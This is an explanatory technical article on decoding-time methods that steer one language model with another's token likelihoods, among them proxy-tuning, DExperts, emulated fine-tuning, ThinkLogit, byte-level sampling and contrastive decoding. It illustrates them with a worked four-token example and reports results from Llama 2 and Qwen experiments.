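# Using a reference model's token likelihoods to steer another model's generation

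## What does it mean to steer one model with another's token likelihoods?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the program makes this choice outside the network, a second model can influence it. The second model reads the same text and produces its own list of probabilities. A rule then combines the two lists, or uses one to check a choice made from the other.

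The generator is the model that writes the text, and the reference model is a second model whose probabilities steer the writing. In several methods, the reference is a pair of models. Researchers have used this arrangement for various reasons. Further training of a very large model is expensive, and it is impossible without access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by using a small trained model to shift a larger model's probabilities. Other groups wanted better prose or faster generation, and some hope that a weaker, trusted model could keep a stronger one in check. The idea also applies beyond text. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) steers large image and video generators with pairs of smaller ones.

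### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A token is a piece of text, such as a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The models used in *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) split "unicorn" into two tokens, "unic" and "orn". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and vocabularies differ between model families. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) gives vocabulary sizes of 50,295 tokens for Microsoft's Phi 2 and 151,665 for the Qwen 2.5 family.

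The prefix is the prompt plus the text written so far. Given a prefix, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities sum to 1 and make up the model's next-token distribution. To illustrate how the steering methods work, suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the generator gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 after some prefix.

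The network doesn't produce these numbers directly. It produces a raw score for each token, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(w)), where s(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

If the generator's logits are 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0, their exponentials are about 10, 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives the four probabilities above. Adding 5 to every logit would not change the probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor. A logit is therefore the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token after that prefix. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses this to show that adding logits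 multiplies distributions.

Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.68 and that of D falls below 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the distribution is flatter, with A at 0.38 and D at 0.12. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of A approaches 1. This limit is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

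The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A passage of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.50, has a probability of about 8 in 10³¹. Log-probabilities are easier to handle because they add where probabilities multiply. The natural logarithm of 0.50 is −0.69, so the same passage has a log-probability of about −69. Two models can be compared on a passage by subtracting the second model's log-probability from the first's. The difference, called the log-probability ratio, is positive when the first model gives the passage a higher probability and 0 when both give it the same probability.

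KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)),

which is the average log-probability ratio over tokens drawn from p. Take as q a small model that has had some further training and gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05. The divergence from the generator to the small model is 0.52, and in the other direction it is 0.38. The first figure is higher because half of the generator's draws are A, which the small model makes five times less likely, whereas only a tenth of the small model's draws land there. Which direction a method keeps small has real consequences, since a token that p uses and q rules out completely makes KL(p‖q) infinite.

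### What changes during steering

This kind of steering is online, meaning that it changes the text as the generator writes it, without changing any model's weights. Once the reference model is removed, the generator behaves exactly as it did before. The reference model has to run for every answer, whereas training takes a lot of compute once, up front, and permanently changes the model.

In machine learning, "online" also describes methods that keep updating weights as new data arrive. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, online speculative decoding, which keeps training a small model on users' queries. It also describes ways to change a fixed model's behaviour without a second model, such as rewriting the prompt or adding vectors to the network's internal activations. These change what the generator computes, while steering by token likelihoods acts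 only on its output.

Small interventions can still have large effects, because each selected token joins the prefix and both models condition on it from then on. If steering replaces token A with token B, the generator predicts the next token given B, which may lead to an answer it would rarely have produced on its own.

### Where a reference model can act

Wang and colleagues sort recent methods by technique into contrastive, guided and parallel decoding. For steering, it is more useful to sort them by when the second model's probabilities are used, because this determines how much those probabilities can change the output.

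A reference model's token likelihoods can alter the distribution from which the generator's next token is chosen. In proxy-tuning, Liu and colleagues subtract the logits of a small untuned model from those of its tuned version and add the difference to the generator's logits. Li and colleagues instead subtract a much smaller model's log-probabilities from the generator's, reasoning that the small model shows the large one's faults in a stronger form. A plausibility cutoff also removes any token whose generator probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. Guided decoding adds a reward, a score for how desirable a continuation is. *GenARM* (2024) trains a language model to supply such rewards token by token, and *PARM* (2025), which builds on it, writes the reward for a passage as the sum of that model's token log-probabilities.

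A reference model can also accept or reject tokens that another model has already proposed. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes a few tokens, a target model scores them all in one pass, and a rule based on the ratio of the two models' probabilities determines which to keep. At the first rejection, the procedure discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token (*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026). *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) proved that the resulting text has exactly the distribution the target model would have produced alone, however bad the draft model is. Whether this counts as steering depends on whether the reference model is the draft model or the target model.

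A reference model can also be used to choose among passages after the generator has written them. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples several continuations from the generator and keeps those with the highest log-probability ratio between a small tuned model and its untuned version. The passages can be whole answers or chunks of a few tokens, with sampling and selection repeated for each chunk.

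These entry points require different kinds of access. Altering a distribution requires the generator's probabilities, which commercial services increasingly withhold, partly for security, as *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) notes. It also normally requires a shared vocabulary, because a score for the token "unic" can't be added to a list that has no such entry. Choosing among passages requires only the text, which the small models can split into their own tokens. According to *AdaFuse* (2026), token-level combination has to work over a large vocabulary at every step, while combining longer segments risks letting one weak segment spoil the result. A selector is also limited to the passages the generator wrote.

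### Averaging and multiplying

If the reference model does alter the distribution, the two obvious ways to combine its probabilities with the generator's are to average them and to multiply them. The table shows both combinations of the generator with the tuned model, and adds the small model's untuned version to the example.

| Token | Generator | Small tuned model | Small untuned model | Average of generator and tuned | Normalised geometric mean of generator and tuned |
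|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The geometric mean of two probabilities is the square root of their product. For A it is √(0.50 × 0.10), about 0.224. The four square roots add up to 0.892, so dividing each by 0.892 gives a distribution (the last column adds up to more than 1 only because of rounding). Averaging the two models' logits and applying the softmax gives the same result. Adding the logits instead of averaging them corresponds to using the product without the square root, which gives a more sharply peaked distribution but ranks the tokens in the same order.

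Both combinations make B the most likely token, and they give similar probabilities because the two models' probabilities for any token differ by at most a factor of five. If the tuned model's probability for A drops from 0.10 to 0.001 and the difference goes to B, the average for A falls only to 0.25, while the normalised geometric mean falls to 0.03.

Averaging the two models' probabilities with equal weights leaves every token with at least half the probability that either model gives it, so a high probability from one model is enough to keep a token, however low the other's is. Under multiplication, a very low probability from either model is enough to remove it. Averaging therefore lets the reference model introduce tokens that the generator would hardly ever write, but gives it little ability to block any. Multiplication lets the reference model block tokens, including good ones to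 which it mistakenly gives a low probability.

Multiplying the two models' distributions has a mathematical justification. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats decoding as choosing a distribution q that maximises the expected model score minus λ times a penalty. If the score is the generator's logit s(v) and the penalty is the KL divergence from q to a reference distribution r, the best q is proportional to r(v) · exp(s(v)/λ). This is a tilted distribution, meaning one model's distribution reweighted in proportion to the exponential of a score. At λ = 1 it is exactly the product of the two models' distributions. The geometric mean has a similar justification. *Information from coincidences* (2026) points out that it has the lowest average KL divergence to the distributions it combines. In the four-token example, that divergence is 0.115 for the geometric mean, slightly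 lower than the 0.121 for the ordinary average.

Multiplying doesn't always give better answers than averaging. *Information from coincidences* tested both rules on GPT-2, a small, early language model, using three paraphrases of each prompt in place of three separate models, and measured the probability of the correct next token. Multiplying did better on colours of things and chemical symbols, averaging did better on capital cities and arithmetic, and the fifth task was too small to show which was better. An equal-weight geometric mean can also be worse than the best single distribution in it, because the weak ones pull it down.

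Chijiwa and colleagues also found that multiplication and averaging performed about equally well when combining separate models. To deal with the vocabulary problem, they first converted each model into an equivalent one that uses only tokens common to both. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, two small models that each scored about 34% alone reached 39.3% with multiplication and 38.1% with averaging. Two larger models, which scored 71.3% and 76.7% alone, reached 81.1% with multiplication and 81.9% with averaging.

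Multiplying worked poorly with cruder ways of matching the vocabularies. One merges the two vocabularies and sets each model's probability to 0 for any token it lacks. With this method, averaging still gave 35.0% for the small pair, but multiplying gave only 2.6%. A zero from either model makes the product zero, which probably explains much of the drop. It can't explain all of it, because restricting both models to their common tokens creates no such one-sided zeros and still gave only 6.4%. Multiplication seems to be sensitive to distorted probabilities in general, which is a concern for anyone using a poorly calibrated reference model, meaning one whose probabilities don't match how often its predictions are correct.

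Proxy-tuning and guided decoding multiply the generator's distribution by a factor derived from other models. Contrastive decoding divides by another model's distribution, because it subtracts that model's log-probabilities. Speculative decoding and choosing among passages leave the generator's distribution unchanged and use the second set of probabilities as a test.

| Method | What the reference model supplies | Which model has the last word |
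|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning | The difference between a small tuned and a small untuned model's logits | Neither alone; the token comes from the combined distribution |
| Contrastive decoding | A weaker model's log-probabilities, to subtract | The generator on which tokens are eligible; the subtraction ranks those that remain |
| Speculative decoding | Proposed tokens if it is the draft model, the acceptance test if it is the target model | The target model |
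| Guided decoding | A reward for each possible next token | Neither alone; the token comes from the combined distribution |
| Choice among candidate passages | A log-probability ratio for each passage | The reference pair, but only among passages the generator has written |

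## How does proxy-tuning transfer a small model's training to a larger model?

Proxy-tuning measures how training changed a small model and makes the same change to a larger model's output. Three models read the same prefix: the generator, a small tuned model, and that small model as it was before tuning. For each token v, the rule computes a new logit,

s(v) = s_gen(v) + α · (s_tuned(v) − s_untuned(v)),

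where α sets the strength of the correction. Liu and colleagues leave it at 1 in their main experiments. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so at α = 1 the rule multiplies each of the generator's probabilities by the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the four-token example:

| Token | Generator | Tuned ÷ untuned | Product | Result |
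|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.50 | 0.450 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.25 ÷ 0.15 = 1.67 | 0.250 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.875, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Token C gets the biggest boost, even though the tuned model gives B a higher probability, because training raised C by a larger factor. Training didn't change D's probability, so D changes only because of the rescaling.

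Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the tuned model's, without dividing by the untuned model's, would give 0.19, 0.67, 0.14 and 0.01. C would fall slightly, even though training raised the small model's probability for it, and D would fall to nearly zero only because the small model gave it a low probability both before and after training. The division cancels the small model's original probabilities and keeps what training changed.

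### From DExperts to proxy-tuning

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the formula in *DExperts* to make GPT-2 less toxic. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and another on comments that at least half the annotators had. They added the logits of the first copy, the "expert", and subtracted those of the second, the "anti-expert". The model they subtracted was therefore trained toward the behavior they wanted to avoid, whereas proxy-tuning subtracts a model that has had no further training.

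With α = 2, the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 13%. The text became somewhat less fluent, with its perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger model) rising from 25 to 32. Sampling from the non-toxic expert alone only lowered the share of prompts to 46%, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between the two models. Using an expert and anti-expert much smaller than the generator reduced toxicity at least as much, though fluency fell somewhat further. Training each of them on about 650 comments was enough to match the strongest earlier method.

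DExperts applies the correction only to tokens to which the generator already assigns fairly high probability. Proxy-tuning applies it to the whole vocabulary, so it can promote tokens the generator would almost never generate on its own.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, reached the same arithmetic while studying what a model learns in pretraining, the long first stage on a huge body of text, and what it learns in later tuning. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, combines the pretraining of a model of one size with the tuning of a model of another size. In their example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The large pretrained model puts probability on the right city, but also on his year of birth, which doesn't answer the question. The small tuned model answers with a place, but the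 wrong one. The ratio of the small tuned model's probabilities to the small untuned model's is higher for places than for years, and multiplying the large model's probabilities by this ratio gives the right city.

Across three model families, applying a small model's tuning to a large pretrained model achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from using a large tuned model. The reverse combination, a large model's tuning applied to a small pretrained model, improved helpfulness more. This fits the common view that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. However, the scores came from GPT-4, which agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so its judgments were probably more accurate than the annotators' but still noisy.

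The method can also combine corrections from different small models. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one small model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then took a weighted average of the two corrections. Changing the weight moved the generator smoothly between the two aims without retraining. In 2024 Alisa Liu, who had led the work on DExperts, and a partly different group named the method proxy-tuning and tested it on standard benchmarks.

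### Why the ratio acts as a reward

The formula has a justification in the theory of training from feedback. Such training usually pursues a high reward while penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. For a starting model p₀ and a reward r(y) for each answer y, it looks for the distribution p that maximises

E_p[r(y)] − β · KL(p‖p₀),

where E_p is the average over answers drawn from p, and β sets the price of drifting. This is the trade-off that justified multiplying distributions, with whole answers in place of tokens. The best p is again a tilted distribution, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022):

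p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the second formula for r(y) and substitute it into the first. The objective becomes β log Z − β · KL(p‖p*). Only the second term depends on p, and it reaches its best value, 0, when p equals p*.

Mitchell and colleagues run the argument backwards. Given a tuned model and its untuned version, the reward that would have produced the one from the other is

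r(y) = β · log(p_tuned(y) / p_untuned(y)),

plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so makes no difference. The log-probability ratio is therefore an implicit reward. Nobody has to write it down or train a separate model to predict it. (Weak-to-Strong Search uses the same ratio to rank whole passages.)

Suppose someone trained the large model on this reward with a penalty β′. Its best distribution would be its original distribution multiplied by the small model's tuned-to-untuned probability ratio raised to the power β/β′. This is the proxy-tuning rule with α = β/β′. Setting α to 1 emulates training the large model with the same penalty as the small one, and a higher α emulates a lighter penalty.

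The argument applies to any tuned model, whatever method produced it, since the ratio exists as long as the untuned model gives every answer some probability. But for the small model alone the formula is an identity, because multiplying the untuned probabilities by the ratio of tuned to untuned gives back the tuned ones. The only substantive assumption is that training would have changed the large model in the same way.

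That assumption is most plausible when the reward comes from an outside source, such as human ratings, that applies equally to models of any size. It is less plausible when models are trained to imitate a fixed set of examples. If the small and large models both learned to imitate the examples perfectly, they would end up with the same distribution, however different they were at the start. In the four-token example, the large model would then give A and B probabilities of 0.10 and 0.60, like the small tuned model, and proxy-tuning's 0.14 and 0.51 would be wrong. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, which applies the same formula to small models trained on different data, notes that an exact match requires the change in the large model's logits to be linear in the change in the small pair's. Since this may fail, the paper also tests a cruder rule that bans the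 tokens on which the small pair differs most.

Some evidence suggests that the correction needs to be right at only a few positions. *RAST* (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with the same models before that training. At every size tested, the original model would have chosen the same token at more than 95% of positions in the trained model's answers. This makes transfer between sizes more plausible, but it doesn't establish that training changes the same tokens in a small model as in a large one.

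The derivation also concerns whole answers, while the rule works one token at a time. Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale the probabilities at every token. This is exact when the generator and the pair are the same size, but otherwise it is an approximation, because it ignores whether a promising token leads to continuations that the small pair would score badly. Proxy-tuning can therefore go wrong in two ways, by targeting the wrong distribution or by sampling inexactly from the right one. Korbak and colleagues draw this distinction for methods of this kind in general.

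### The Llama 2 results

Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). They used the 7B chat model and its untuned version to steer the untuned 13B and 70B models. For code, the tuned model was a 7B Llama 2 model trained further on Python. The table gives percentages for the 70B model.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned, alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned directly |
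|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Grade-school maths | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, free answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Writing Python functions | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Programming problems from Stack Overflow | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

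On the first five tests, proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models, and 91% of the gap at 13B. These figures overstate how much proxy-tuning contributes, because the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the 70B gap and 87% of the 13B gap by the same calculation. It scores this well because much of what the tests measure is whether a model follows instructions and avoids abuse, which it could already do. A fairer measure is how much proxy-tuning adds to the small tuned model, which varies a lot between tasks.

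In maths, proxy-tuning added 9 points at 70B but closed only about half of the gap to direct tuning. A pair tuned specifically on these maths problems did better, taking the 70B model to 53.9%, compared with 40.6% for the small tuned model alone and 67.9% for direct tuning. On misleading questions with open-ended answers, proxy-tuning gave true answers more often than direct tuning (92.3% against 85.8%), and its answers were only slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage some of its knowledge, which proxy-tuning leaves in place.

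On code, the steered models did worse than the small tuned model in three of four comparisons. The exception was the 70B model on Python functions, which scored less than two points higher. A possible reason is that the formula can be regrouped as the small tuned model's logits plus the difference between the logits of the large and small untuned models, so steering can beat the small tuned model only if that difference is useful. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised in code. Yet direct tuning of the 70B model reached 89.2% on Python functions, so a larger model can clearly benefit from the training in ways that the small pair's logits don't transfer.

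Proxy-tuning mostly changes how the larger model works through an answer. In maths solutions, it raised the probability of the chosen tokens by 0.13 on average to the left of an equals sign, where the model has to set up the calculation, and by 0.06 to the right, where only one result is correct. It can also teach a format. The maths training data put four hash signs before each final answer, and more than 99% of the larger models' proxy-tuned solutions also had them, although the larger models had never seen the format themselves.

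Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, on multiple-choice questions about recent news. Training on relevant articles raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying the resulting correction to GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the small model was far weaker than GPT-3.5 both before and after training.

### A small reasoning model as guide

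Llama 2 predates reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, check them and backtrack before answering. This behavior is harder to transfer than politeness or a format, because the generator has to sustain it over thousands of tokens. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer it with a method they call ThinkLogit. The generator was Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't reason at length. The guide was a 1.5B model trained on long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and they subtracted the logits of the same model before this training. They sampled eight answers per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long, and averaged the accuracy.

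They also trained a second version of the guide on the generator's errors. For each maths problem in a training set, they sampled answers from both models and looked for pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. They then trained the guide on 10,000 such pairs to prefer the right answer, whichever model had written it. This teaches the guide to correct the generator's mistakes without changing its right answers, so the method no longer depends entirely on the assumption that training changes the small and large models in the same way.

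| Benchmark | 1.5B guide | 32B generator | Guided | Guided, after training on errors | 32B trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
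| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 75.4 |

Guidance raised the generator's average score from 35.0% to 42.5%, a relative gain of 21.5%. This closed 30% of the gap to a 32B model trained directly on 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The guided model beat both the generator and the guide on every benchmark, although it barely beat the guide on AIME 2025. Training the guide on the generator's errors increased the relative gain to 24.2%, only about one more percentage point on average. This extra training helped with maths and slightly hurt programming, which isn't surprising since it used only maths problems.

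Both kinds of training pair mattered. On AMC 2023, the 32B model scored 57.2% with a guide trained only on cases where the guide had been right and the generator wrong, and 51.9% with a guide trained only on the opposite cases. Both scores are below the 62.2% it reached with a guide that had no extra training.

The longer answers alone don't explain the improvement. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues replaced the generator's end-of-text token with "Wait" to make it keep writing. Its AIME 2025 answers grew from about 1,100 tokens to 8,000, but its accuracy fell from 8.3% to 7.1%. Guided answers averaged about 6,000 tokens and scored 19.2%.

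The same version was sensitive to the choice of α. At half strength (α = 0.5), accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 5.8%, below the generator without guidance, and at α = 1.5 it was 13.3%. On AMC 2023, both settings were far worse than no guidance. The researchers also had to leave the first 100 tokens unguided, because applying the correction from the start led to repetitive text. Shifting a model only partway towards long reasoning may be worse than not shifting it at all. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues varied α on misleading questions, truthfulness rose steadily as α increased.

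A 7B guide raised the 32B model to 35.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 22.5% when the same model used a 1.5B guide. The comparison leaves out the 7B guide's own score, so it is unclear how much the 32B model contributed. In another test, a 1.5B guide that scored 30.0% alone raised an already well-trained 32B reasoning model from 45.8% to 47.5%. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, that gain is only four more correct answers out of 240, so it is weak evidence that a guide can improve a much stronger model.

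*DoubtLess* (2026) gets a useful correction without training any model. It runs one 0.6B model with two prompts, one for brief reasoning and one for verbose reasoning, and adds the difference in logits to a 32B model's logits. This made the large model's reasoning 31% shorter. Assigning the same adjustments to random tokens changed the length by only 1%, so the shortening depended on which tokens the adjustments favoured. Running the small model twice per token added about 4% to the computation, but answers arrived 24% sooner because they were shorter.

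### Setting the strength at each step

A fixed α applies the same strength to every token, even though some tokens depend on the skill the small model learned and others on knowledge only the generator has. *On Giant's Shoulders* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces dynamic logits fusion, which chooses a new α at each step. The method uses KL divergence in both directions to measure how far training moved the small model's distribution, then searches for the α that moves the generator's distribution about as far.

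In the four-token example, the KL divergence from the tuned to the untuned small model is 0.23. At α = 1, the divergence from the steered to the original generator is 0.29, so the correction shifts the generator more than tuning shifted the small model. With the direction reversed, the divergences are 0.32 for the small pair and 0.36 for the generator. An α of about 0.9 is the best compromise between the two directions.

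With a 13B Llama 2 generator and 7B tuned models, this raised the average over five benchmarks from 44.4% with a fixed α of 1 to 46.1%. Training the 13B model directly gave 47.8%. The 7B tuned models alone gave 44.1%, so fixed-strength proxy-tuning was hardly better than using the small models. Fan and colleagues report closing 96.4% of the gap to direct training, but that figure is 46.1 divided by 47.8. The untuned 13B model scored 29.9%, so the method closed about 90% of the gap.

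Choosing α this way avoids fixing the multiplier, but it assumes that training would move both models equally far, and a large model that can already do a task should need to move less. It also can't make a poor pair of small models improve the generator. With 1.1B models, fixed-strength steering cut the 13B generator's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 51.3% to 39.9%. Adjusting the strength raised the score to 48.3%, which was still lower than without steering.

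The search adds little time. Processing 1,000 examples took 166 seconds with the 7B pair, compared with 158 seconds with a fixed α. Both are much slower than a directly trained 13B model, which took 60 seconds, because three models run instead of one. The overhead shrinks as the gap in size between the large model and the small pair grows. Zhang and colleagues' 32B model ran only about 25% slower with its 1.5B pair than alone.

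### Steering across different vocabularies

The three models can come from different families, but they need a shared vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues avoided this requirement by matching each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other. Their Qwen guide then improved generators from three other families on maths problems by up to 25.9 percentage points. However, approximate matching can distort the probabilities, because tokens with similar spellings may function differently.

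Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, remove the mismatch by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. A byte is the basic unit in which computers store text, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. Every model then assigns probabilities to the same set of possible bytes.

ByteSampler starts with all the token sequences that could have produced the text so far, including those whose last token extends past the end of the text. After "hypot", one sequence might spell "hypothesis" and another "hypotenuse". ByteSampler adds up the probabilities of all the sequences whose next byte is "h", then does the same for "e" and every other possible byte.

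The number of token sequences that could spell a text grows exponentially with the text's length. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, always splits a given text in the same way, so ByteSampler can discard every sequence that the tokenizer would never produce. It finds these by checking pairs of neighbouring tokens. Only one sequence remains except near the end of the text, where the few remaining branches add, on average, less than one extra token of computation. The conversion is exact except for any probability that the model puts on the discarded sequences. Generation is slower because each letter now needs its own step, and a typical English token contains four or five letters.

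Hayase and colleagues had every model predict bytes and steered an untuned Llama 3.1 8B with two OLMo 2 1B models from a different developer, one tuned and one untuned. The steered model scored 76.6% on grade-school maths, compared with 55.3% for the untuned Llama and 51.9% for the small tuned model. On MMLU, it scored 59.5%, compared with 27.8% for the untuned Llama and 35.2% for the small tuned model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, the steered model and the small tuned model both scored 33.5%, while the untuned Llama scored less than 1%.

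These gains over the small tuned model are much larger than Llama 2's, but part of the MMLU gain probably comes from getting Llama to use knowledge it already had. Its score of 27.8% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and an 8B model should have enough knowledge to score higher. Hayase and colleagues don't compare the steered model with a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so their results don't show how much of the benefit of direct tuning the 1B pair supplied.

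## What does contrastive decoding gain by subtracting a weaker model?

Contrastive decoding subtracts a weak model as an example of what to avoid, so a high probability from that model counts against a token. Li and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, call the generator the expert and the reference model the amateur. Proxy-tuning also subtracts a small model, an untuned one, but does so to cancel whatever training did not change.

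They had noticed that models of all sizes fail in similar ways on long passages, by repeating themselves or drifting off topic, and that small models fail more often. When a passage starts to repeat itself, both models may give the repeated phrase the highest probability, but the expert usually leaves more probability for other continuations. Li and colleagues therefore give each token v the score

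log p_expert(v) − log p_amateur(v)

and search for the continuation with the highest total.

Their measurements on Wikipedia text support the idea. Repetitive text had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, compared with −3.20 for human writing, so a search for the most probable text will tend to find repetition. Subtracting the weaker model's log-probabilities reversed the order, giving human writing 0.62 per token and repetitive text 0.21. Ordinary sampled text scored 0.59, though, so the subtraction separates human writing from repetition much better than from a typical sample.

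### The plausibility cutoff

The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on their size, and this causes two kinds of error. In one passage where "1961" was a sensible next token, the expert gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion. The amateur's probability was nearly 40,000 times lower, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. The opposite error is to score an obvious token too low. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so "orn" scores close to 0 and much worse tokens can score higher.

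The plausibility cutoff prevents both errors. Li and colleagues set it at 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the expert. This removes "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves only "orn", because any other token would need a probability of 0.099 and the others total only about 0.01. The amateur can therefore change the outcome only where more than one token passes the cutoff. When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff, the score on MAUVE, which rates from 0 to 1 how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

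The four-token example shows the first error. With the small untuned model as the amateur, A wins with the highest ratio (0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 1.25). If the amateur's probability for D falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and its probability for A rises to 0.44, D wins with a ratio of 5, even though the expert gives D only a 5% chance and the amateur's probability for it has changed by only 0.04. A cutoff of 0.2 removes D because it requires an expert probability of at least 0.10, so A wins again. The usual cutoff of 0.1 would keep D, which exactly meets the minimum of 0.05.

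A later version of the method makes this kind of upset less likely. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keep the cutoff but add a strength β to the subtraction:

s(v) = (1 + β) · s_expert(v) − β · s_amateur(v).

This rule multiplies each of the expert's probabilities by the ratio of the expert's probability to the amateur's, raised to the power β. It is the DExperts formula with the expert also serving as the generator. At β = 0 the amateur has no influence, and as β grows the rule's choices approach those of the 2022 rule.

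| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | β = 0.5, no cutoff | β = 0.5, cutoff of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.14 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 0.11 | removed |

At β = 0.5, D's probability doubles, but A remains much more likely. Without a cutoff, D would become more likely than A only at a β above about 1.55.

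### Early results and the choice of amateur

Li and colleagues tested contrastive decoding mainly on open-ended writing. On Wikipedia prompts, they used a 13B model as the expert and a 125M model from the same family as the amateur. They measured diversity by how rarely short word sequences recur, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always choosing the expert's most probable token produced almost constant repetition and scored 0.03, while contrastive decoding scored 0.91. Nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the most probable tokens, scored 0.92 but drifted off topic more. Across all their tests, human judges preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

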